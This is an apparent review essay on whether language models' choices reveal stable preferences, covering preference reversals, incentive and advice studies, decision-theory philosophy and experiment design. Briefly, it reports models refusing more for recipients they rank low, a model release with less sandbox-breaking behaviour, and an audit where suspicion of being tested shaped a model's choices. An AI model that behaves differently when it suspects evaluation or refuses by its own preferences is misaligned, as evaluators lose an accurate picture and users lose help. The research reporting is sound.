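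Answers from separate conversations will sometimes disagree just because the model samples them at random. To deal with this, let c be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and v the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher, with ties counting half. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term covers the human pattern of choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher, and the second covers choosing the riskier gamble and pricing the safer one higher. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher 35% of the time, the terms are 0.52 and 0.07, which add up to a rate of 59%.

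A chooser with no reversal can still have a high inconsistency rate. If c and v are both 0.8, the rate is 32%, made up of two equal terms of 0.16. The difference between the terms is always c − v, so noise that affects choices and prices equally keeps the terms equal. In the experiment, they were far from equal. At the lowest reasoning settings, the human pattern accounted for 38.9 percentage points of a 48.4% inconsistency rate, and the opposite pattern for 9.5. At the highest settings, the two patterns accounted for 25.4 and 5.3 points of a 30.7% rate.

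The experimenter also reported the smallest disagreement possible given the two rates, however the choices and prices are paired. This is the absolute gap between c and v, which averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. With only ten samples per question, sampling error inflates this average somewhat. Even if c and v were both truly 50%, the gap would average about 16 percentage points. Sampling error doesn't inflate the imbalance between the two patterns, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

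Unequal noise is harder to rule out. If a model prefers the riskier gamble but is more erratic when choosing than when pricing, c might be 0.35 and v 0.05. The terms would then be 0.33 and 0.03, which looks like the human pattern even though the model favors the riskier gamble in both procedures. Counting the pairs in which the majority choice and the majority price favor different gambles would exclude this case, much as Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend for the other paradox about gambles.

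When one gamble was plainly better, the models rarely chose one and put a higher price on the other, so they can compare gambles. Many of the other pairs had nearly equal average payoffs, and a small bias in either choosing or pricing is enough to reverse the ranking of such a pair. Someone who interprets the choices as preferences can therefore accept the result and still hold that the models rank clearly different gambles consistently. But a company that asks a model which customer to call first, and then asks what each customer is worth, could get two different orders.

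### From choosing to advising

Some changes of task leave a model's preference ranking almost intact. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed leading models at the UK AI Security Institute. They showed each model every pair from a list of 72 entities that someone might donate to, and asked which it preferred. In separate queries, they asked it to rank 36 of those entities from most to least preferred. The two orders had a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 in all five models.

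The researchers then had the models advise a user who wanted to donate. The models' advice about pairs of recipients correlated with their earlier preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a model divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. The advice came from fresh conversations, so the models weren't repeating earlier answers to stay consistent.

Advising someone which of two charities to support is close to saying which one is better, so the advice shows preferences carrying over only to a similar task. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, and Slama and colleagues point out that this may have led the models to use their own views. This objection applies less to the models' refusals. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83, although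 nobody had told them to treat recipients differently.

The link was weaker when the preferred entity would only benefit from the model's success. In one test, the user could donate competition winnings to a named recipient if the model answered reading questions correctly. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they ranked higher, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks in which the models used tools, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

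### Working for an outcome

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a fuller test of effort, in which models were offered outcomes they had earlier ranked high or low as prizes for good writing. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, but not the most expensive ones. They first fitted utilities to each model's pairwise choices, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The options were policies and rescuing different numbers of people or animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and were nearly always higher for saving more members of a group than for saving fewer.

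Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model completed the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged the two texts without knowing about the outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders, and the majority decided.

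The models did not write better for the outcomes they preferred. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons ties. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

| What the researchers compared | Share of wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
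| High-ranked outcome or care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| With or without a plea for maximum effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Larger differences in utility didn't detectably raise the win rate either (slope 0.0040, 95% interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). Even a prize of saving 1,000 people did not produce better writing than a competition with no stated prize. A plain plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. The texts became longer and used less common words, and a separate model that coded them for specific strengths found, for example, deeper arguments in the essays and more fluent translations.

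Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes should not count as evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. Their result is strong for the tasks and models they tested. The interval allows for a small effect, but its upper end is only 3.6 percentage points above chance, while the plea for effort added nearly 27 points.

### Did the writing test give preferences a fair chance?

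A preference for an outcome doesn't always make someone work harder for it. Suppose that extra effort raises a writer's chance of winning an essay contest from 50% to 70%, but lowers her utility by one unit. The effort is worthwhile for a prize worth 10 units, because it adds two units to her expected winnings, but not for a prize worth 3 units, where it adds only 0.6. If effort didn't lower her utility, she would try her hardest for both prizes, and we couldn't tell from her essays which she preferred.

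Critics of the experiment similarly argued that quality might already be at its limit, because developers train models to produce good work whatever the reason for the request. The researchers reply that the preferred outcomes didn't beat the children's hospital prompt either, and that the plea for effort easily beat that prompt. The models could therefore have written better for the preferred outcomes.

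This answers the objection about a limit on quality, but the plea may work mainly because the model is following an instruction to write something better than an ordinary essay, rather than because it is trying harder. A prize changes only the stakes, not the request. The researchers also chose these tasks because a strong instruction had improved results on them in earlier trials. A similar instruction made no difference on three standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. The 76.8% therefore shows that a change can be measured on these tasks, but it is weak evidence of how much pleading helps in general.

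The models might also have recognised that no sponsor would really save 1,000 lives because of an essay. The researchers reply that harmful outcomes, such as funding a bioweapon, made the writing worse when they appeared in the same kind of prompt, even with refusals excluded. They add that the models' written reasoning, which they examined in one version of the test, rarely showed suspicion and more often treated the offer as real. This is reasonable evidence, but a model trained to avoid dangerous topics could write worse after reading about a bioweapon whether or not it believed the offer.

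The preference interpretation is also easiest to defend with the harmful outcomes. The writer in the example has a reason to lose if the prize is worse than nothing, even if she doesn't mind the effort. The researchers didn't fit utilities to the harmful outcomes, but any plausible ranking would place them near the bottom. The main experiment may show a similar pattern. The preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps. The researchers attribute this to policies, because the models seemed to write worse for those they ranked low. (A ban on abortion was among the three lowest-ranked policies for most of the models.) No group of outcomes had a significant trend of its own, so this is only weak evidence. It fits a model that avoids helping outcomes it ranks very low but doesn't try harder for those it ranks high.

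All seven models had gone through post-training, which may have broken an earlier link between their preferences and how well they write. People who care about a cause often write better for it, and a model trained only to predict text might imitate them. The researchers agree that such models would be interesting to test, but see no reason to expect that they would act on preferences more readily. The study also had no human comparison, and a conscientious essayist might write equally well to save one life or a thousand.

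### What models say about their motivation

Asking models how motivated they are gives more encouraging results. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. Repeated ratings of the same task had an average correlation of 0.88. The models gave high ratings to explaining computer code, for instance, and low ones to counting to a billion.

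The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate conversation. When a model picked the same task twice, its earlier rating of that task was on average 12 points higher than its rating of the other task. When it switched between the two, the ratings didn't differ significantly. The prompt told the model to carry out the task it chose, but the researchers stopped it after it had named the task, so it never did the work.

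In other conversations the models did the tasks, and they did better on those for which they had reported more motivation. Correlations between the ratings given beforehand and overall performance were about 0.33. But the tasks differed as well as the motivation, so the models' ability at each task could explain the correlation. A model may report little motivation to count to a billion because it can't, and it will also do badly when it tries. Motivation ratings rose with the models' ratings of their own mastery, which supports this explanation. Zhou and Ackerman avoided the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

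Nahum and colleagues also added incentives to a fixed task. Promising a reward of $1,000 raised the model's reported motivation and made it more likely to choose the task, but such incentives had mixed effects on the quality of the work. Telling the model that its effort was futile or the task meaningless reliably made the work worse. As in the competition, negative information about a task had a clearer effect than positive information, although one of the negative messages was close to an instruction because it said there was "no point in trying hard".

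Some of the ratings seem to describe a human speaker. The models gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they can't do. Across 60 tasks, their ratings correlated at 0.47 with how motivating people expected a typical person to find each task. If a prompt about motivation leads a model to simulate a speaker, the model's ratings and choices can be consistent even if that speaker has little influence on how well the model does the tasks.

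Some evidence suggests that a model represents a task's value even when the prompt doesn't call for a comparison. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a linear probe trained on a model's internal activity as it reads a single task. The probe predicts the utility that researchers fitted to the model's choices between pairs of tasks. But the model may not use this information when it does a task, and the same limitation applies to the probe in *Utility Engineering*.

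### Principles and particular cases

People don't always follow the principles they endorse, and Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether the same is true of models. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and used ten paraphrases of each to estimate how often a model's answers favored a principle. They then counted how often the model's choices in specific cases matched that principle. In one case, a self-driving car could avoid five pedestrians by swerving and hitting someone else.

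If the model endorses principle A with probability p and follows it in particular cases with probability q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero if p and q are equal. With invented rates of 90% for endorsing the principle and 50% for following it, the divergence is 0.51. The plain difference between the rates, 40 percentage points, is easier to interpret. On that measure, the average gap was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. (The published divergences need some care. One is zero for a question where the two rates differ by 31 points, which is impossible.)

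With gaps this large, a model's general statements are a poor guide to its particular choices. But the gaps aren't all failures of procedure invariance, because some of the paired questions are about different things. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching case, the model plays a man called Peter and picks one of two women. A model could accurately describe what most people want and still give Peter different tastes. In another pair, the model agrees that language models should avoid gender stereotypes, and then has to say whether a nurse is "she" or "he". Neither answer is neutral, so the model can't do what it said it should.

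### Probabilities and the cost of a wrong diagnosis

Medical decisions allow a more careful comparison of a model's statements and its choices. Whether to diagnose an illness depends on how likely the illness is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. An odd-looking choice may therefore come from unusual beliefs or unusual preferences, and researchers need to separate the two.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared the probabilities that models stated with the decisions they made. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout the details of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or, in children, a condition causing fever or crying. Each model stated the probability of the condition in one conversation and decided in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning,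 giving 16 combinations of model setup and condition.

The researchers tested two consequences of a model acting on its stated probability. Neither test requires assumptions about how bad each mistake is. First, the stated probability should reflect all the model's information relevant to the decision. Among patients to whom the model gives a 30% chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses should turn out to be ill as often as those it doesn't. If the diagnosed patients are ill more often, the model used information that its stated probability left out. Second, the model's decisions should shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

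All 16 combinations failed the test of whether the stated probability was complete. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% on average for Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The decisions almost always moved in a consistent direction. Llama on fever was the one clear exception. A model that acts on one belief but reports it imprecisely would show the same pattern. For example, it might say 30% for patients whose risk it treats as 25% or 35%. For the strongest models, then, stated probabilities correspond to their decisions fairly well.

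In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues used the stated probabilities to estimate preferences. They gave a cost to each false alarm, missed illness and deferral:

- expected cost of diagnosing = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- expected cost of ruling out = p × cost of a missed illness
- expected cost of deferring = a fixed amount

If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, for instance, diagnosing has a lower expected loss than ruling out whenever p is above 20%. The researchers used a logit model to find the relative losses that best fitted each language model's decisions. They also asked the language models to state these losses, both in general and for particular cases. The table shows how often the models made the decision with the lowest expected loss.

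| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the case | Costs fitted to decisions | Fitted, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The stated costs describe the decisions badly, so these models can't reliably report the trade-offs they make. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions. Some of the matches are also weaker evidence than they look, because in some settings a model deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral fits that behavior whatever cost the model assigns to a missed illness.

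The last column shows a more serious problem for the idea of a fixed preference. When the researchers copied a model's own probability from another conversation into the prompt, a set of costs described the decisions better, but the costs were different. The models deferred less, as though deferring had a higher cost. Showing a model its own probability should not change how bad it considers a missed illness.

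The fitted costs also helped to predict how much the models would improve when the researchers told them which costs to use. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. But when the researchers supplied the correct probability of illness, predictions that held the fitted costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised this to 0.75, but the refitted costs described the models' choices under the new prompt, and the old preference had not carried over.

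The evidence best supports the preference interpretation when the second task also calls for a judgement about the same options, as ranking and donation advice do. This matters in practice because advice is a large part of what people use these models for. No experiment discussed here has reliably shown that a model works harder for an outcome because it ranks that outcome higher, and prices and trade-offs can change with the question. A ranking fitted to a model's choices may therefore predict which charity the model will recommend, but not how well it will write the charity's appeal.

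## Is the contrast between a distribution and a preference a real one?

A critic can object that response distributions and preferences are compatible accounts of a model's choices, because every agent's behaviour is a conditional distribution over actions. With enough information about a shopper, we could write down the probability that she buys tea given the shop, the price and what she drank this morning. Being able to do this would not be evidence that she doesn't like tea. On this view, the distribution describes her behaviour and the preference summarises it, as an average summarises a set of exam marks.

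The objection is hard to dismiss because people fail many of the same tests as language models.

### People also construct their answers

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. He quotes a story about three baseball umpires, in which the first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks many human preferences are like the third umpire's pitches.

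In one experiment, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% chose the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives.

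In another experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, participants chose between two bets that were both worth nine chips on average. About half chose the safer bet, and 87% of them then asked a higher price for the riskier one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit such results. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the preference reversals persisted.

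In their later book, *The construction of preference* (2006), Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ask in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different orderings. Anyone who argues that a language model has no preferences because its prices contradict its choices has to answer the same question about the people in the casino.

People's inconsistencies follow patterns. Slovic reports that about 90% of the preference reversals in one study came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and only 10% from intransitive choices. The most common mistake was overpricing the long shot. The researchers suspected that a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar prizes. When they replaced the money with prizes such as cinema passes, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%, as they had predicted. Two later studies eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition,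 feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Slovic also limits his claim to decisions that are important, complex or perhaps unfamiliar. A constructed preference can still be predictable if we know how the question affects it. The similarity between people and models is a good reason to apply one standard to both, but it doesn't show whether a given model meets it.

### What is a preference supposed to be?

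The critic's objection is strongest on the view that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2005) defend in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. For them, "she prefers x to y" just means that she would choose x over y. Evidence from brain scans or interviews matters only if it leads to new predictions about choices. On this view, it makes no difference that a language model's choices come from logits and sampling. The linear probes that seem to find utilities inside a model would also be irrelevant, unless they predicted choices that the fitted utilities missed.

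Burkhard Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues against this view with a thought experiment. Suppose a black box selects x when it could have had y. Gul and Pesendorfer equate welfare with choice, so on their account the box is better off with x. If we then learned that the box contained a machine, most economists would want to withdraw that conclusion. But a machine can copy any finite set of a person's choices, so we could never have learned what was in the box from the choices alone. Schipper concludes that economists already rely on other evidence when they decide whose welfare counts.

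He also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every possible machine, whether its choices satisfy a given list of axioms. The proof relies on machines that may never stop computing, so it doesn't rule out testing a language model that answers with a single letter.

Another problem is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The economics blog Noahpinion (2015), in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, gives the example of share prices, which reflect both investors' attitudes to risk and their expectations. Prices alone can't separate the two, but a survey of expectations might, and could also help predict future prices. For a similar reason, Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of an illness before estimating how the models weighed each kind of mistake.

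The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences are mental states that help to cause choices. They are overall comparisons of options and lead to action only in combination with beliefs. If a vegetarian orders a soup without knowing that it contains beef stock, her order doesn't reveal a preference for beef. The chapter *rationality preferences and utility theory* describes how people choose when they know everything relevant. They rank the options, rule out any that aren't available, and choose the highest one left. On this account, the ranking exists before the choice and explains it, so a language model with nothing inside it that played this role would have no preferences, even if it passed every behavioural test.

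Daniel Dennett's account lies between these two. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. For example, we can usually predict a chess program's next move better than a beginner could if we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett doesn't require the program to have a separate internal state for wanting to win. In 2024, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein applied this kind of account to ChatGPT, along with a rival account that does require the right internal states. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether ChatGPT has the stable dispositions to act that a mind would need.

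Shanahan and colleagues would attribute any apparent preference to a simulated character instead of the model. We would still need to know when the character's answers are regular enough to count as a preference. We can apply both Hausman's and Dennett's accounts to the character, though a defender of Hausman's view would have to explain how a character can have mental states.

### A seminar about the word "beliefs"

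Some disagreements about models' preferences are mainly about words. Jessica Hullman (2026) parodies one in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a dialogue on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. A speaker presenting a study of how language models make medical decisions mentions the models' "beliefs", and the audience objects that only people can believe things. The speaker offers "subjective distributions", "belief-like representation", "risk representations" and finally "pseudo-probability vectors", but somebody objects to each until the moderator ends the talk.

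Hullman described the technical meaning of "belief" in an earlier post, *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025). Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella starts with a probability of rain, updates it on new information, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The updated probability is that person's belief. In a comment on the dialogue, Hullman writes that the speaker faced "a genuine bind" because "belief distribution" is the conventional term, and she has never seen anyone object to it for idealised rational agents. She adds that she isn't recommending casual use of "belief" for language models.

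The speaker points out that people's reported beliefs also vary with how people are asked and often break the rules of probability, but researchers can still look for properties that beliefs should have, such as some correspondence to behaviour. The speaker adds that whether a model's stated probabilities match its decisions doesn't depend on what we call them, and that the same is true of preferences. The audience's worry is still reasonable outside a seminar, where "the model prefers" may suggest that the model has feelings about the outcome.

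### One set of choices, many possible rewards

There is a deeper problem with inferring preferences from choices, and more data can't solve it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. If π is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation, then

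p(R) = π

An observer sees only the agent's policy. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because the planner that turns rewards into a policy could ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Without assumptions about the planner, we therefore can't infer anything about the agent's rewards from its behaviour.

Suppose that a model always takes a sure 50 dollars over a gamble. At least three explanations fit:

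- Every action has a reward of zero, and the planner takes the sure sum regardless.
- Taking the sure sum has a reward of 1 and gambling has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- Taking the sure sum has a reward of −1 and gambling has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the last explanation for being needlessly complicated, as we normally would. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations above. None of them can therefore be much more complex than the simplest pair.

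A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify all her biases, including why an irrelevant number affects what she'll pay for chocolate more than what she'll pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. But it has been proved, for any reasonable programming language, that if a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, then reversing both also fits and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

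The result about opposites carries over to the logit model. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a token's logit equals κV + ζ, where V is the value of the option. Changing the signs of both κ and V leaves every logit the same. The portfolio data therefore fit equally well whether the model likes returns, dislikes risk and tends to choose what it likes, or dislikes returns, likes risk and tends to choose what it dislikes. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such explanations "prediction-identical", meaning that no future choice will favor one over the other.

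Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable reward or a mistake. People make them about each other all the time. Dennett makes one when he starts by treating the system as rational, which excludes an agent that always picks what it likes least. Experimenters make one when they treat the effect of an option's content as a preference and the effect of its position as a bias.

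Economists know this kind of problem as identification. Pranjal Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) describes it as the defining challenge of work with observational data, and economists deal with it through explicit assumptions and careful research designs. The result therefore doesn't prevent us from attributing preferences to a language model, but anyone who does so should state their assumptions.

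How much the assumptions matter depends on the purpose. Either explanation of the portfolio choices is good enough to predict the next choice. But someone who wants to give the model what it prefers needs to know which explanation is right, because the two imply opposite actions.

### Does a distribution for every prompt explain anything?

The response-distribution interpretation also faces an objection. If every prompt has its own distribution, the account fits any data, which makes it as uninformative as reading utilities off the logits within one prompt. Attributing a preference to a model rules out at least some patterns of answers. On this account, though, a researcher who knew the exact percentages for 10,000 prompts would still have no basis for predicting the answer to the next one.

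The same criterion can answer both objections. It is reasonable to attribute a preference to a model when a few parameters, fitted to some prompts, predict its answers to held-out prompts nearly as well as a separate distribution for each prompt. The separate distributions have a large advantage because the researcher estimates each one from other answers to the same prompt, whereas the few parameters are fitted without any answers to the held-out prompts. The separate distributions therefore show roughly how well anyone could predict a single answer.

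Dennett argued similarly in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. On that view, the critic is right that a preference is a summary, but only some sets of answers have a good summary.

Log loss is a convenient way to compare predictions, and lower is better. If a prediction gave probability p to the answer that occurred, its loss is −ln p, and we average this over all the answers. A prediction of 80% has a loss of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

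For an invented example, return to the choice between a sure sum and a 50% chance of 120 dollars. Two language models, X and Y, answer questions with sure sums of 40, 50 and 70 dollars, always in the same wording, and happen to give the same answers. For a sure sum of s dollars, their log-odds of taking it fit

0.06 × (s − 40) ± 0.8

where the sign is plus if the sure sum comes first and minus if it comes second. At 50 dollars, this gives the familiar 80% and 45%. The experimenter then rewrites the question, offers sums of 45 and 60 dollars, and predicts the answers from the old formula.

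| Held-out prompt | Predicted share taking the sure sum | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45, listed first | 75% | 78% | 35% |
| $45, listed second | 38% | 35% | 8% |
| $60, listed first | 88% | 86% | 55% |
| $60, listed second | 60% | 63% | 20% |

She then compares the formula with three other methods. The first is a coin toss. The second uses only the order of the options and predicts the average rates from the original questions, which were 81% when the sure sum came first and 50% when it came second. The third estimates a separate distribution for each prompt from enough extra answers to make sampling error negligible.

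| Method of prediction | Log loss, Model X | Log loss, Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Order only | 0.582 | 0.851 |
| Formula with value and order | 0.562 | 0.845 |
| Separate distribution for each prompt | 0.560 | 0.529 |

For Model X, the formula does almost as well as the separate distributions, achieving 98% of the possible improvement over a coin toss, although it has only three numbers and the experimenter fitted them to a different wording. For Model Y, it does worse than a coin toss. With a separate distribution for each prompt, Model Y's answers are on average slightly more predictable than Model X's, so overall noise doesn't explain the difference. An experimenter who used only the original wording couldn't have told the two models apart.

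For Model X, order alone achieves 83% of the possible improvement, so most of the formula's success comes from position bias. The values of the sums account for only the remaining 15 percentage points. A fair test of a preference therefore has to include alternative explanations that ignore the outcomes, just as a test of the shopper's preferences has to consider whether the shopper always circles the top line.

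Model Y may also have preferences. If we replace the 40 in the formula with 70, it predicts 33%, 9%, 55% and 20% for the new wording, all close to the model's actual answers. Model Y values the sums in an orderly way in both wordings, but it needs a much larger sure sum to give up the gamble in the new one. If the same shift occurs whenever a prompt calls the gamble an investment, one extra number would cover all such prompts, and the result would look like the constructed but predictable preferences that Slovic describes. But if every new wording needs a new number, the formula ends up almost as long as the list of distributions it was meant to summarise.

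There is no natural threshold for "nearly as well", so researchers should choose one before they see the results and base it on the intended use. A rough ranking may be enough to predict which charity a model will recommend, but estimating its exchange rates between lives requires much more precision.

The criterion also changes how we should read some of the earlier evidence. Mazeika and colleagues reported 92% accuracy for GPT-4o on held-out pairs of outcomes, in the same wording used to fit the utilities. This does test prediction, but Models X and Y could both have passed. Mazeika and colleagues' runs with other wordings are closer to what the criterion requires, though they fitted new utilities to each run instead of using the old utilities to predict the answers. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, Gemma 4 resembled Model X when the wording changed, and the small Llama model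 was more like Model Y.

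## How should an experiment on model choices be designed and read?

Before testing whether a ranking predicts a model's answers to new prompts, a researcher has to decide which new prompts count. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure its estimand. For an experiment on model choices, a reasonable estimand is

θ = average of P(A | w, m, t, f) over all wordings w in W

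where m is the model version, t the sampling setting, f the answer format, and W the population of wordings that the claim covers. "The model prefers A" doesn't specify any of the four, so two researchers could both publish that sentence after measuring different things.

### What does the claim cover?

Even the model version can be hard to identify. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable blocks a request about biology, Claude Opus 5 responds instead. An experimenter who asks Fable to choose between two biology tasks may therefore record Opus 5's choice.

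The sampling temperature and the answer format can each change the result. A model that picks A 51% of the time at a temperature of 1 picks it every time at a temperature of 0. GPT-4o stopped favoring some countries' citizens over others once it could answer "No preference".

The population of wordings is the hardest to settle because it depends on how the claim will be used. A company that sorts customer requests with one fixed prompt only needs to know how the model answers that prompt. Someone who claims that a model is cautious in general needs to test a much wider range of wordings.

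Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, show how much the range can matter. They offered a small open-weight model, Qwen3 (4B), a choice between a sure sum S and a chance p of a larger gain G, and varied the prompt template and all three numbers. They then fitted the curve

log-odds of gambling = s × (pG − S) + k

where pG − S is the gamble's advantage in average payoff, s is how strongly the model responds to that advantage, and k is any general leaning towards gambling. With neutral prompts and reasoning switched on, the model changed from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the average payoffs were equal. When the prompt had it simulate fear, it almost never gambled. When the prompt had it simulate anger, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure sum.

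So the same model is close to neutral about risk in one set of prompts and extremely cautious in another. This is compatible with the preference interpretation, since fear makes people more cautious too. When Tak and colleagues added a pattern for fear to the model's internal activity instead of its prompt, the shift was gentler and still depended on the payoffs. But anyone who publishes an estimate of risk aversion should state whether W includes prompts that set a mood.

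Prompts in an experiment may also differ from ordinary ones because the model can recognise them as a test. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that suspicion of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A judge scored each transcript after an investigator had examined the model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's size, or even its direction.

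Suppose that 43% of the prompts in an experiment look like tests to a model, and that it picks the less harmful option 95% of the time on those and 80% of the time on the rest. The experimenter will report 86%, but users whose prompts never look like tests will see 80%. Experimenters could check for this difference by putting the same choice inside realistic work and seeing whether the rate changes. This would be better than comparing answers that mention a possible test with answers that don't, because prompts that look like tests probably differ in other ways too.

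### A thousand answers to twenty wordings

In another invented example, an experimenter writes 20 wordings of a choice between A and B, samples each one 50 times, and finds that the model chose A 62% of the time. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) = 0.015

and the 95% margin of error, which is 1.96 times as large, would be about 3 percentage points. A would seem to have a safe majority.

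However, all 50 answers to one wording share whatever that wording does to the model. Suppose that the model's true rate of choosing A varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.20. The variance of the average is then

0.20² / 20 + 0.196 / 1,000 = 0.0022

The first term comes from having only 20 wordings, and the second from having only 50 samples of each. The 0.196 is 0.62 × 0.38 minus 0.20², which is the variance left in a single answer once we know its wording. The square root of the two terms' sum is 0.047, so the margin is about 9 points, and the average for wordings in general could be anywhere from 53% to 71%. The 1,000 answers estimate that average about as precisely as 107 independent ones would.

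More samples of the same wordings would hardly help. Even with 5,000 samples of each, the margin would be 8.8 points. Spreading the same 1,000 calls over more wordings helps a great deal:

| Wordings | Samples of each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 9.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 points |
| 500 | 2 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.0 points |

One sample per wording gives the smallest margin, but with it the experimenter can't distinguish a model whose rate varies between wordings from one that chooses A 62% of the time in all of them. Two samples per wording are enough, because two answers to the same wording would agree 53% of the time if the rate never varied and 61% of the time with the variation in the example.

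The 9-point margin is right only for a claim about wordings in general. If a company's software will send only these 20 prompts, the first term drops out and the margin is 2.7 points.

A user who sends one prompt may care less about the average than about how often A loses its majority. If the rates follow a bell curve, the share of wordings in which the model chooses A less than half the time is

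Φ((0.50 − 0.62) / 0.20) = Φ(−0.6) = 27%

This figure is also rough. A would lose its majority in 44% of wordings if the true average were 53%, the bottom of the margin, and in 15% of wordings if it were 71%, the top.

### A logit model with a term for wording

A bell curve with these numbers gives about 3% of wordings a rate above 100%, which is impossible. A hierarchical logit model avoids the problem by working with log-odds. For sample i of wording j, it is

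log-odds of choosing A = c + b × o_ij + u_j, with u_j drawn from Normal(0, τ²)

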